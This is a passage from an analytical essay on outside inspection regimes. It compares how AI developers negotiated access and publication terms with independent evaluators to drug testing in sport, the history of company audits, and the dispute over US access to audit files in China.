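In October, a few weeks after the pledges, Reuters reported that both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two sources, anonymous because the talks were private, said the demands were still strict on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

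Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

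These replies narrow the dispute but do not settle it. Anthropic confirmed that it kept the right to approve newcomers, and its lowest tier includes that right. OpenAI's contracts required written approval for publications as recently as 2025, so a demand for control in early October would have continued its existing practice. The final terms are looser than those the sources described, at least for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo at OpenAI. Public attention may have contributed, although Anthropic's position was apparently changing before the article appeared.

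### Inspecting without leaks

The companies' fear of leaks has some basis. Evaluators work for several developers, and thieves may find a small nonprofit an easier target than a large company. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents in which attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its computer systems. METR believed the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive.

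One remedy is to keep the material on the company's premises. OpenAI's protocol provides for a secure on-site environment, and METR's team at Anthropic works on Anthropic's hardware. An assessor can then read a document without keeping a copy, and the company can record who opened what. The company could also use those records to infer what an assessor is investigating.

Other measures restrict people. Reuters learned of proposals to have company employees watch embedded teams at work and to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once. A watching employee would discourage frank conversations with staff. Exclusivity would limit companies' choice of evaluators in a field with few qualified ones, and if it covered whole organisations, METR could not serve both Anthropic and OpenAI, as it now does. Anthropic has chosen a milder rule. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent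 chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded METR team's work. This barrier prevents files from moving between teams. A cooling-off period is better suited to protecting what people remember, because technical secrets lose value quickly when models change within months.

Secure computing could make some visits unnecessary. The evaluator's test and the company's model both go into a protected computer, which hides the test questions from the company and the model from the evaluator. The computer runs the test, releases only the kind of result that both sides agreed on beforehand, and produces a signed record of which program it ran. Anthropic's small trial with the UK AI Security Institute had the same aim. The approach suits questions that a program can test, such as how often a model gives dangerous instructions.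 It cannot reveal why managers overruled a warning, and it depends on the company loading the model it actually uses.

### Did OpenAI retreat from its pledge?

Critics compared OpenAI's November agreements with what Altman had said. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She asked people to imagine an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. She thinks staff interviews matter because employees can tell assessors what they are missing.

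Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve individual members of the research teams and had set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which is a reason to treat its characterizations with caution, but its strongest point comes from OpenAI's own announcement. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than the one METR had proposed in October. METR ideally wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

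Mowshowitz gave OpenAI more credit. He considered the partners credible and the investigations valuable, and he noted that nobody had forced the company to do anything. But he concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He also found it notable that OpenAI presented the agreements as honouring the White House Accord and left out the pledge of 12 September, which had promised much more.

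OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It told NPR that it expected to deepen these relationships and share what it learned so the industry could establish good practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right that OpenAI's terms are narrower than its chief executive had promised. The lack of an official standard explains why the companies' terms differ, but not why OpenAI's fell short of that promise. OpenAI already had guidance. Brundage and colleagues had published their assurance levels in January, METR had described the access it wanted, and OpenAI had written its own principles in September. Anthropic, also working without a standard, had given METR broader terms a month earlier. Even so, a first attempt with four organisations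 at once is a sensible way to learn what works.

It is harder to tell how voluntary this cooperation was. Mowshowitz saw no compulsion, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concluded that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act. California sued the company over the loss of control of its agents in the same week as the announcement. The dates suggest that the cooperation was partly voluntary and partly a response to pressure. METR's reviews and the four-company exercise came before the Hugging Face attack, so developers were already cooperating when they were under much less pressure. The promises of employee-like access and freedom to publish came after the attack, when legislators and the public were watching and both companies had a strong reason to look trustworthy.

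Other developers faced less scrutiny and had promised less. Google and Meta gave METR access for the spring exercise, and xAI has given METR access and tokens. All three signed the one-page accord, which left each company to decide what an independent evaluation would involve.

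## Drug testing in sport

Unlike AI companies, which negotiate the terms of each outside inspection, elite athletes accept terms that others wrote. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sports bodies and governments set up in 1999 and fund jointly, maintains the World Anti-Doping Code. Sports federations, Olympic committees and national anti-doping agencies sign the Code and write it into their own rules. Athletes who compete under these rules agree to give urine and blood samples at events and at home.

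### Consent as a condition of entry

According to WADA's *World Anti-Doping Code 2021*, athletes accept the anti-doping rules "as a condition of participation", much as they accept the rules of play. A swimmer can refuse, but then cannot race at any level where swimmers are paid.

In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights considered whether such consent is free. The German speed skater Claudia Pechstein, whose federation had banned her over her blood values, had to take her dispute to sport's own arbitration court. The judges held that she had not accepted this freely, because her only alternative was to give up her profession. They allowed the arbitration system to continue, but ruled that she should have had a public hearing, as she would have in an ordinary court. A condition of entry can therefore make parties accept inspections they would otherwise refuse, but whoever imposes it may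 owe them a fair procedure.

Refusing a test does not help an athlete who expects to fail it. Under the 2021 World Anti-Doping Code, which applies until the end of 2026, refusal is itself a violation and carries the same four-year ban as a positive test for a steroid.

| Violation | Usual ban | Main adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Presence or use of a substance such as an anabolic steroid | 4 years | 2 years if the athlete proves that she did not cheat intentionally |
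| Presence or use of a "specified" substance, which an athlete might plausibly take for other reasons | 2 years | 4 years if the agency proves intent; as little as a reprimand if the athlete was not significantly at fault |
| Evading or refusing a test, or tampering with one | 4 years | 2 to 4 years in exceptional circumstances |
| Three whereabouts failures within 12 months | 2 years | Down to 1 year, depending on fault |
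| Trafficking, or giving an athlete a banned substance | 4 years to life | Depends on seriousness |

In individual sports, an athlete who tests positive at a competition also loses her result there, along with any medal and prize money. An agency can add up to two years to a ban for aggravating circumstances, and it can suspend part of a ban if the athlete helps expose other people's violations.

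Tests at competitions would miss most doping, because a drug taken in training can improve performance after its traces are gone. Agencies therefore test without notice, and athletes in a registered testing pool must report where they will be. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* describes the strictest American version, in which athletes in the highest risk group choose a one-hour testing slot for every day of the year. An athlete who is not at the reported location during that hour has missed a test.

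The whereabouts rule leaves a gap that the refusal rule was meant to close. An athlete who has just taken a drug can avoid testers by staying away from home, and she faces no penalty until her third whereabouts failure in 12 months. Even then the ban is two years, not four. WADA has narrowed the gap by not allowing the ban to be reduced to one year when last-minute changes of location suggest that the athlete was avoiding testers. The rule also ends some athletes' careers without any evidence of doping. The American sprinter Christian Coleman, then world champion at 100 metres, missed the Tokyo Olympics because of whereabouts failures, although he had never tested positive.

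Athletes are strictly liable for a positive sample. The agency has to show that the substance was in the athlete's body, but not that she meant to take it or was careless. For most substances, any quantity is enough. Intent and fault matter only later, when a panel sets the length of the ban. An athlete who proves that she bore no fault avoids the ban but still has a violation on her record. Without strict liability, a doper could blame a supplement or a massage cream, and an agency could rarely prove otherwise. But the rule also requires innocent athletes to find out how a trace of a drug entered their bodies, often months afterwards. A comparable rule for AI developers would hold a company responsible for an undeclared training run without proof that a manager had meant to hide it.

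WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and keeps presence, refusal and whereabouts failures as separate violations. The 2021 Code offers a reduced ban to an athlete who took in a drug through a contaminated product and was not significantly at fault, and the new Code extends this relief to other sources of contamination, such as contact with another person.

### The athletes' dilemma

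Many athletes accept these intrusions because they want their rivals to face them too. The philosopher Gunnar Breivik used game theory to analyse doping in 1987, and a simple version of his analysis with invented numbers shows the problem.

Two equally good athletes compete for a prize worth 100. If both are clean, each wins half the time and expects 50. A drug gives its user a 90% chance of beating a clean rival, but taking it means a loss of 10 in money and health. If both take it, each again wins half the time but expects only 40.

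| | B stays clean | B dopes |
|---|---|---|
| A stays clean | A 50; B 50 | A 10; B 80 |
| A dopes | A 80; B 10 | A 40; B 40 |

A and B each gain 30 by doping, whatever the other does. Both therefore dope and receive 40, although each would receive 50 if neither did. Promising to stay clean does not help, because either athlete would still gain 30 by breaking the promise.

Testing solves the dilemma if it makes the expected penalty larger than 30. If a ban and the lost prize and sponsorship add up to a penalty of 200, the chance of detection has to exceed 15%. If the chance is only 5%, the penalty has to exceed 600, which may be more than an athlete near the end of her career has left to lose.

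Who else is tested also matters. Suppose tests deter everyone they cover, each athlete loses 2 from the intrusion, and an untested rival dopes.

| Athletes subject to testing | Payoff to A if she would dope when untested | Payoff to A if she would never dope |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 10 |
| A alone | 8 | 8 |
| Everyone | 48 | 48 |

An athlete who would never dope gains 38 from universal testing, more than anyone else. But if she alone is tested, she bears the intrusion and still loses to a doped rival. So she can campaign for universal testing and still refuse to be tested alone, even if she has nothing to hide. A careful AI developer may have the same reason to support mandatory audits while declining a voluntary one.

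However, the clean athlete's objection to being tested alone is weak, because she would lose only 2. A sponsor could change her mind by paying slightly more than that for proof that she competes clean, but it is hard to make such proof convincing. In 2008 the cyclist Lance Armstrong announced a personal testing programme and said he would publish the results, but he dropped it within months. He later admitted doping for all seven of his Tour de France victories.

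### How much doping the tests miss

Laboratories analysed 288,865 samples in 2023, and 0.80% contained evidence of a banned substance or method, according to AthleticsAfrica's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. Magyar Hírlap's *WADA* (2025) gives 297,965 samples and a rate of 0.78% for 2024. These rates understate how common doping is in elite sport.

Drug tests are a poor measure of doping, because a test finds only what is in the body at that moment. Suppose an athlete takes a drug once a year and it remains detectable for ten days. A test on a random day has less than a 3% chance of finding it, and ten such tests have about a 24% chance. Athletes who know the detection times can reduce these chances by planning when they take the drug, and some substances have no reliable test.

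Researchers have tried to get round the problem by surveying athletes in a way that makes it safe to answer honestly. The best-known attempt took place in 2011 at the world athletics championships in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports answers from 2,167 athletes.

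Each athlete read the questions on a tablet and thought of someone whose date of birth she knew. If that person was born between the 1st and the 10th of a month, she answered whether the birthday fell in the first half of the year. If the birthday was later in the month, she answered whether she had knowingly broken the anti-doping rules in the past 12 months by using a banned substance or method. Nobody else knew which question she was answering, so a "yes" did not incriminate her.

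The group's answers still reveal how common doping is. About a third of athletes should get the birthday question, and half of those should answer yes. If π is the share of athletes who doped, then

share answering yes = (1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × π).

If 46% of all answers are yes, for example, π comes to 44%.

The estimate was 43.6% for Daegu (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 47.9%) and 57.1% for Doha (52.4% to 61.8%). Only 0.5% of drug tests in Daegu and 3.6% in Doha were positive, according to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*. The 2018 paper also cites an estimate of about 14% from the Athlete Biological Passport, a record of an athlete's blood values over time that can show the effects of doping after the drug has left the body.

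The confidence intervals account only for sampling error, not for athletes who misread the instructions, answered at random or lied. After testing how much such behaviour could distort the results, the researchers put the minimum figures at 30% for Daegu and 45% for Doha.

A second survey at the same events produced much lower figures. Athletes saw five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) estimated from these answers that 21.2% of athletes in Daegu had doped (interval 9.7% to 32.7%) and 10.6% in Doha (1.8% to 19.4%). Petróczi designed the method and also worked on the 2018 paper.

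Petróczi's group had evidence that many athletes had not followed the instructions. One of the answer buttons in the second survey was labeled "0 or 5", and honest athletes should have chosen it about 6% of the time, whether or not they had doped. In Daegu nearly 13% chose it. In the best-fitting model, about 32% of respondents had not complied. The group also pointed out that most other indirect surveys of elite athletes gave doping rates between 0 and 25%, and that the two methods had again given very different rates in a separate study, 55.4% for the birthday-question method and 12.8% for the counting method.

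Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, defended the higher estimates. Their best argument concerns dietary supplements, which athletes have little reason to lie about. The counting method put supplement use in Doha at 8.6%, whereas the original method gave 70%, close to the figure in other research. They suggested that athletes had lost count of the true statements because they had to add them up in their heads. A model that allowed for this gave at least 36.7% doping in Daegu and 39.9% in Doha. It fitted the Doha answers better than Petróczi's model did, but the Daegu answers worse, so the counts alone cannot show which model is right.

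The supplement result is a good reason to distrust the low figures, but it does not establish the high ones. The birthday-question method also depends on athletes following instructions, and the larger body of research suggests a rate in between. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*, combined 34 studies and found that 22.6% of competitive athletes in multi-sport samples had ever doped. *Hidden figures* shares several authors with that paper. *Charting the Scientific Landscape of Indirect Estimation Models in Doping Prevalence Research* gives a pooled past-year rate of 14.3% for competitive athletes, but reports that an average of nearly 29% of respondents did not follow the survey instructions. Many of these studies covered national or local athletes, who may have less reason to dope than a world championship finalist.

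Most of these estimates are well above the share of tests that were positive. In Daegu, even the lower survey estimate was about forty times that share. The exception is Doha, where the lower estimate's interval is wide enough to include the share of positive tests. The Code's four-year ban is severe, but many athletes evidently think they can avoid it.

### Organisers and their stars

Scientific limits explain part of this gap, and the interests of the people who run sport may explain more. In the inspection game, an undetected violation harms the inspector, but a sports league may suffer more from a violation it detects.

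Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2016), in *Nobody's Innocent*, added customers to the game. In their model, spectators and sponsors who leave a sport after a scandal weaken the organiser's incentive to test. Suppose that a league loses 30 when a star tests positive, and that serious testing has a 20% chance of exposing one. Serious testing then costs the league 6 on average, plus the laboratory bill, while superficial testing loses it nothing. Athletes know that the league has this incentive to test superficially, so they dope. Customers who want clean sport therefore encourage doping when they punish an organiser for finding it.

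Buechel and colleagues concluded that organisers would have to be open about their testing, though openness alone would not solve the problem. If customers can see how many tests a league runs and how good they are, they can leave a league that does not look for doping. But they must also be willing to stay with a league that looks and finds some. Similarly, if customers leave an AI developer whenever an audit finds a fault, the developer will prefer an auditor that reports none.

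The Australian National Audit Office found weaker testing arrangements in sports that helped to pay for their tests. It examined Sport Integrity Australia, the national anti-doping agency, for the three years to June 2024. The agency generally planned tests according to the risk of doping in sports where the government mostly funded testing. In six major professional sports (Australian football, cricket, soccer, rugby league, rugby union and basketball), it negotiated the number and timing of tests with each sport's governing body under a service agreement. The agency could not show that it based these plans on risk, and its testing did not fully cover the off-season and pre-season, when athletes might expect the least chance of being caught.

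The auditors assessed the quality of the inspection but not its effect, since they did not estimate how many players were doping. Sport Integrity Australia accepted all seven of their recommendations, but replied that the recommendations covered a small part of its duties and that WADA's latest review had found it fully compliant with the Code. The audit office considered the negotiated plans inconsistent with the Code's principles, which makes this reply less reassuring.

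Some organisers have had more direct motives. Lamine Diack led the international athletics federation until 2015. In 2020 a French court convicted him of corruption for his part in a scheme that took money from Russian athletes in return for delaying action over their suspected doping. The federation also had some control over the 2011 survey. An embargo delayed publication until 2016, and the researchers submitted their paper late that year, after the federation approved it.

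National agencies may also favour athletes from their own country. In June 2026 WADA discussed a working group's plan to stop the host country's agency from choosing which athletes to test or handling the results at major events. According to Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026), an independent body would do this work, as one already does at the Olympics, and the host agency would help with logistics and education. Foreign athletes should also consent more readily, since they can be more confident that their local rivals will face the same tests.

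### Baseball's anonymous survey

American baseball players belonged to a powerful union that could refuse testing, so the league had to bargain for their consent. In 2002 the union agreed to a trial in which players would give samples for an anonymous survey during the 2003 season, with no penalties. Testing with penalties would begin the next year only if more than 5% of the tests were positive.

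A group of Chicago White Sox players reportedly considered refusing the anonymous survey test, because a refusal counted as a positive result and would help push the total over the 5% threshold. Like the clean athlete in the dilemma, they wanted testing for everyone, and they were prepared to be counted as dopers to get it. They eventually took the test, but the positive results passed the threshold anyway, and testing with penalties began in 2004.

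The union and the league had intended to destroy the records, but federal prosecutors subpoenaed the records first, as part of an investigation into BALCO, a Californian company that had supplied steroids to athletes. Destroying evidence under subpoena is a crime, so the union kept them. In April 2004 federal agents searched the testing company with a warrant for the results of ten players. They took data on many more, including a list of about a hundred who had apparently tested positive.

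Courts later ordered the government to return the records of players whom the warrant did not cover, and a federal appeals court upheld those orders in 2009. By then, journalists citing anonymous sources had already named Alex Rodriguez, Sammy Sosa, Manny Ramirez and David Ortiz that year as players on the list. Rodriguez admitted using banned drugs. Ortiz denied it, and in 2016 the baseball commissioner, Rob Manfred, said that scientific doubts about some of the results had never been resolved because the number of positive tests had passed the threshold without the disputed ones.

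The players had kept to the agreement, and neither the league nor the testing company had intended to break it. Confidentiality failed because someone outside the agreement had the power to demand the records and a key linking names to samples still existed. A promise of secrecy protects the inspected party only if the law recognises it or the inspector no longer holds the data. The same risk could deter an AI developer from opening its files to an evaluator, since prosecutors or a plaintiff's lawyers might obtain the evaluator's notes.

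Testing in baseball continued after confidentiality was broken. The union accepted heavier penalties in January 2005. Congress summoned players to a televised hearing in March and threatened to legislate, and in November the union agreed to raise the penalties again. The breach made the players' goodwill harder to rely on, but it did not give them the power to withdraw from testing. A leak would be a greater risk for an outside evaluator whose access depends entirely on goodwill.

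### Russia's laboratory data

In Russia, people responsible for catching dopers helped protect them. Grigory Rodchenkov, a former director of the Moscow anti-doping laboratory, revealed in 2016 that he and the security service had swapped athletes' urine containing banned drugs for clean samples at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who investigated for WADA, concluded that a state-directed scheme had benefited more than 1,000 athletes across some 30 sports.

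WADA suspended Russia's national anti-doping agency, RUSADA, in 2015 and reinstated it in September 2018 on the condition that the Russian authorities hand over the Moscow laboratory's data by the end of the year. The data would help WADA identify individual dopers. Russia missed the deadline, and WADA's team copied the data in January 2019.

WADA could check the data because a whistleblower had given it an earlier copy of the laboratory's database in 2017. When its investigators compared the two, they found that someone had deleted or altered test results before the handover. Someone had also planted messages suggesting that Rodchenkov had extorted money from athletes. Without the earlier copy, WADA would have found it much harder to recognise what was missing. An auditor that gets its evidence from the party it is auditing needs an independent record to compare it with, and here that record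 came from an insider who took a considerable risk.

In December 2019 WADA imposed four years of sanctions on Russia. The country could not host major championships, and its athletes could compete only as neutrals, after showing that they had no connection with the doping scheme or the altered data. RUSADA appealed. A year later the Court of Arbitration for Sport agreed that the data had been manipulated, but cut the period to two years. It also let athletes wear the word "Russia" alongside a neutral label, and no longer required them to prove that they were not involved. At the Tokyo Olympics, 335 Russians competed under the initials of their Olympic committee and won 71 medals.

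The arbitrators said they had considered proportionality and the need to encourage a new generation of Russian athletes to take part in clean sport. The concern is reasonable, because a ban on a country falls largely on people who had no part in the offence. Some of the athletes in Tokyo had been children when the scheme began. But it is strange that an athlete who tampers with her own sample normally faces four years, while a country whose officials had corrupted a whole laboratory's records faced two, and its athletes could still compete.

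It is also unclear whether the sanction punished anyone who could have prevented the offence. Russian investigators, not RUSADA, controlled the laboratory when the data was altered. RUSADA's director, Yuri Ganus, publicly criticised the manipulation and lost his job in August 2020. WADA's rules let it punish the organisation that had signed the Code but gave it no direct authority over the security service or the ministry behind it. An audit regime for AI would have a similar problem if a government helped a developer conceal something, since a fine on the company would not punish the officials who gave the order.

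Although the files had been altered, sports federations used them, together with the earlier copy and stored samples, to sanction well over a hundred Russian athletes. Access to the data led to some correction even without honest cooperation, but only because WADA had evidence from another source.

### The Chinese swimmers and the American dues

WADA has also faced accusations that it was too trusting. Twenty-three Chinese swimmers at a domestic competition in early January 2021 tested positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug that can improve endurance. China's anti-doping agency concluded that traces of the drug in a hotel kitchen had contaminated their food. It recorded no violation and announced nothing. WADA reviewed the case and did not appeal. Some of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics. The public learned of the tests only in April 2024, from *The New York Times* and the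 German broadcaster ARD.

Critics, led by the American anti-doping agency, argued that strict liability should have applied. They said the Chinese agency should have recorded violations, disqualified the results and published the cases, even if a finding of contamination then spared the swimmers a ban. Nobody had explained how a prescription heart drug had reached the kitchen.

WADA replied that the concentrations were very low, that swimmers from different teams had stayed in the same hotel, and that it lacked the evidence to win an appeal. Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor whom WADA appointed to review its conduct, found no sign of favouritism and considered the decision not to appeal reasonable, though he criticised the Chinese agency's handling of the case. His findings weaken the charge of bias, but WADA had chosen him itself, and rivals had no chance to question the explanation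 before they raced.

The United States responded by withholding its contributions to WADA. *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026) reports that the unpaid dues since 2023 had reached $11.4 million by the end of November 2026. WADA had just approved a $56.3 million budget, and its risk committee regarded its finances as its greatest risk. American officials say they are withholding the money to press for an independent audit of WADA, which has called the campaign against it politically motivated.

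The dispute over the swimmers exposes a weakness in WADA's independence, whichever side is right. WADA has to judge athletes from the countries that fund it, and any large contributor that dislikes a decision can stop paying. WADA has less power over governments than they have over it, because they do not sign the Code and it cannot ban a country from competition for not paying.

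## Company accounts and the Chinese audit files closed to US inspectors

Many companies paid for financial audits long before any law required them, whereas athletes accept drug tests because sports bodies require them. A listed company sells shares to investors who cannot inspect its books, so it hires an outside accountant to inspect them on the investors' behalf.

### Audits before the mandate

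The economist George Benston studied companies on the New York Stock Exchange before and after Congress made audits compulsory in the 1930s. Of the companies trading there in June 1935 for which he had earlier data, 82% had used professional auditors in 1926, according to *Auditing the Auditors* (Gunther and Moore, 2002). The figure leaves out companies that failed or left the exchange during the Depression. If those companies were less likely to have auditors, the true rate for 1926 was lower.

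Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in a larger sample. For *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, they searched the annual reports of 1,528 American companies for auditors' statements. Fewer than 30% of companies had an auditor in 1900, and about 80% had one in 1933. The federal mandate of 1934 raised the rate by 8 percentage points at most. Companies covered by the mandate increased their use of auditors slightly more than companies traded outside the exchanges, which it did not cover, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

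Some of these audits were not entirely voluntary. From April 1932 the NYSE, a private body, asked companies to commit to annual audits as a condition of listing. Most companies already had auditors by then, so the condition mainly affected those that didn't.

Companies bought audits because investors pay less for shares in a company they cannot check. Suppose a founder owns a company worth 100 and sells 60% of it. Each dollar of company money he then spends on a private jet costs him only 40 cents, and the new shareholders bear the rest. If the jet is worth 50 cents to him per dollar spent, he will buy it. Investors expect this, so if they think he will spend 20 on himself, they value the company at 80 and pay 48 for their 60%. If an audit costing 2 would limit his spending to 5, they value the company at 93 and pay 55.8.

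| | Without an audit | With an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the 60% he sells | 48 | 55.8 |
| Value of the 40% he keeps | 32 | 37.2 |
| Value to him of his private spending | 10 | 2.5 |
| Founder's total | 90 | 95.5 |

The founder gains 5.5 by paying an auditor to monitor him. Like the good firms in the argument about voluntary audits, he wants outsiders to believe something about his company, but here the audit also changes how he behaves.

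The history supports this explanation. *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm* (Watts and Zimmerman, 1983) traces auditing back to the merchant guilds of medieval England. According to Gunther and Moore's summary of the paper, committees of guild members checked the accounts of the officers who managed the guild's property. Shareholders' committees later did the same in joint-stock companies, and a British law of 1844 largely codified this custom.

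People have little incentive to demand an audit when someone else would bear the loss. American banks were not required to have audits until 1971, and Gunther and Moore cite a study in which 40 of 63 banks had gone without one until then. The government insured most deposits, so depositors had little reason to demand an audit, and government examiners already inspected the banks. An AI developer's investors and customers likewise have little reason to pay for proof that its models will not harm strangers, unless the company would have to compensate the victims.

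### What the law added

Congress responded to the stock market crash of 1929 with two laws. The Securities Act of 1933 required audited accounts in the prospectus for a new share issue, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 led to the same requirement for annual reports. The 1934 act also created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce the rules.

The change in liability may have mattered more than the requirement. Before 1933, investors could sue a company's auditor only for fraud or, after a court decision in 1932, gross negligence. The 1933 Act let them sue for ordinary negligence. Auditors were already reacting to the court decision by promising less. According to Bourveau and colleagues, auditors' statements shifted from vouching for a company's financial position to giving an opinion on whether its accounts followed accepted principles. AI auditors who face lawsuits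 might similarly certify only that a developer followed a procedure, not that its model is safe.

Bourveau and colleagues found that the mandate had no significant effect on the share values of the companies it forced to have audits, or on how easily investors could trade their shares. They acknowledge other research that found investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after the SEC was created. The mandate also affected few companies, because most already complied, so their evidence is a poor guide to what a mandate would do in an industry where deep audits are rare.

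### Inspecting the auditors

A company's managers usually had a large say in choosing the auditor, and the company paid the fee. The economist Linda DeAngelo argued in 1981 that a large audit firm would still resist pressure from a client because giving in could lose it its other clients. Suppose each client brings in a profit of 1, and a firm that hides one client's fault has a 5% chance of being found out and losing all the others. A firm with 100 clients would risk an average loss of 4.95 to keep a profit of 1, so it would report the fault, while a firm with five clients would risk only 0.2 and stay silent. Experimenters in the Indian state of Gujarat later tested directly whether it matters who pays the auditor.

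Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after years of hiding debts. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. This was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by DeAngelo's argument Andersen should have been a reliable auditor. But Enron was a major client for the Houston partners who handled it. Andersen lost its clients and its business in 2002, as DeAngelo's argument predicts, but the prospect of that loss had not stopped those partners from approving Enron's accounts.

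Until 2002, accountants mostly regulated themselves, partly by having firms review one another. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of that year replaced this system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body under the SEC's supervision. PCAOB inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the working papers, in which auditors record what they checked and why they accepted it. They visit the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years.

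The PCAOB gives audit firms a reason to fix faults in their quality controls by keeping its criticisms private for a year and publishing them only if the firm has not fixed the faults by then. It includes deficiencies in individual audits in its public report without this delay, but does not name the client.

Gunther and Moore doubted in 2002 that the industry needed so much oversight. They pointed out that most companies had not had to correct their accounts, and that studies disagreed about whether consulting work made auditors less independent. Their case for leaving auditors to the market is strongest where investors can tell a good auditor from a bad one, which was hard with Andersen because its reputation had been excellent.

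### Files that could not leave China

The PCAOB has authority over foreign firms that audit US-listed companies. It inspects in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for years it could not inspect properly in mainland China, or in Hong Kong when an audit concerned a mainland company. DLA Piper (2022), a law firm, reports that the Chinese authorities invoked state secrets laws. They also objected on sovereignty grounds to a foreign regulator using its powers on Chinese soil. The secrecy concern had some basis, because the working papers for a state oil company or a large internet platform may describe government contracts or sensitive data.

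American law required audit firms in China to hand over their papers, but Chinese law forbade them to do so without permission. The SEC tried to force disclosure by bringing a case against the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks. In January 2014 an SEC judge ordered a six-month suspension of their right to audit US-listed companies. The suspension never took effect, and in 2015 each firm settled for $500,000. The case helped the SEC obtain documents for particular investigations, but it did not open the firms to regular inspection.

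Negotiation achieved little more. In 2013 the PCAOB and the Chinese regulators agreed to share documents in investigations, but a trial inspection a few years later did not lead to regular access. Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022) describes a stand-off of more than a decade. Meanwhile, Chinese companies continued to raise money in New York, so refusal had almost no consequences for them.

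### The threat of a trading ban

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented sales worth about $300 million. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act (HFCAA). Under the Act, the PCAOB decides whether a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms. If it finds obstruction three years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in the shares of companies that used those firms in all three years.

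The ban would apply to the companies, which the Chinese government wanted to prosper, whereas the SEC's earlier case had targeted audit firms that had no power to change Chinese law. Also unlike the earlier case, the ban left American officials little room to back down, because the SEC had to impose it once the PCAOB had made its third finding. The PCAOB made the first in December 2021, which put a ban on course for early 2024. The Senate had already voted in June 2021 to shorten the period to two years, so Chinese companies had to consider that the ban might come in 2023.

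US and Chinese regulators signed an access agreement on 26 August 2022, after months of talks. Compliance Week's *‘A step in the process’* quotes the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, as saying the agreement gave her inspectors all the information they needed, "with no loopholes and no exceptions". The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists three conditions for complete access: the PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and suspected violations to examine; its staff can see whole working papers and keep what they need; and they can question everyone involved in an audit.

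The PCAOB then tested the agreement. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks and inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. It deliberately chose audits of kinds that China had previously closed to it, including those of large state-owned companies. On the first day of fieldwork, one firm disclosed new information that led the inspectors to add an eighth audit. The inspectors also asked for documents to be taken off the premises at two points in the inspection, and the Chinese authorities met both deadlines.

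The arrangement let China keep a formal role. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) said that American inspectors would receive documents through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in interviews. The PCAOB agreed that its staff could read certain items, such as personal data, but not copy them. This managed access allowed the CSRC to present the inspections as cooperation between regulators, while the PCAOB described them as complete.

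On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction and reset the count of years toward a trading ban. About 200 Chinese companies had faced removal from American exchanges, according to *Chinese firms avert delisting as U.S. audit watchdog gets full inspection access* (Prentice, Xie and Heavey, 2022). Later that month Congress shortened the period to two years, so any new obstruction would lead to a ban sooner.

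The PCAOB had some reason to be generous, because it was judging the success of its own negotiations and the alternative was a ban that would have hurt American shareholders as well as Chinese companies. But the details it published and the inspection results make a hollow agreement unlikely.

### What the inspectors found

In May 2023 the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four KPMG Huazhen audits it had inspected and in three of the four from PwC Hong Kong. Such a deficiency means the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, though the company's accounts may still have been correct.

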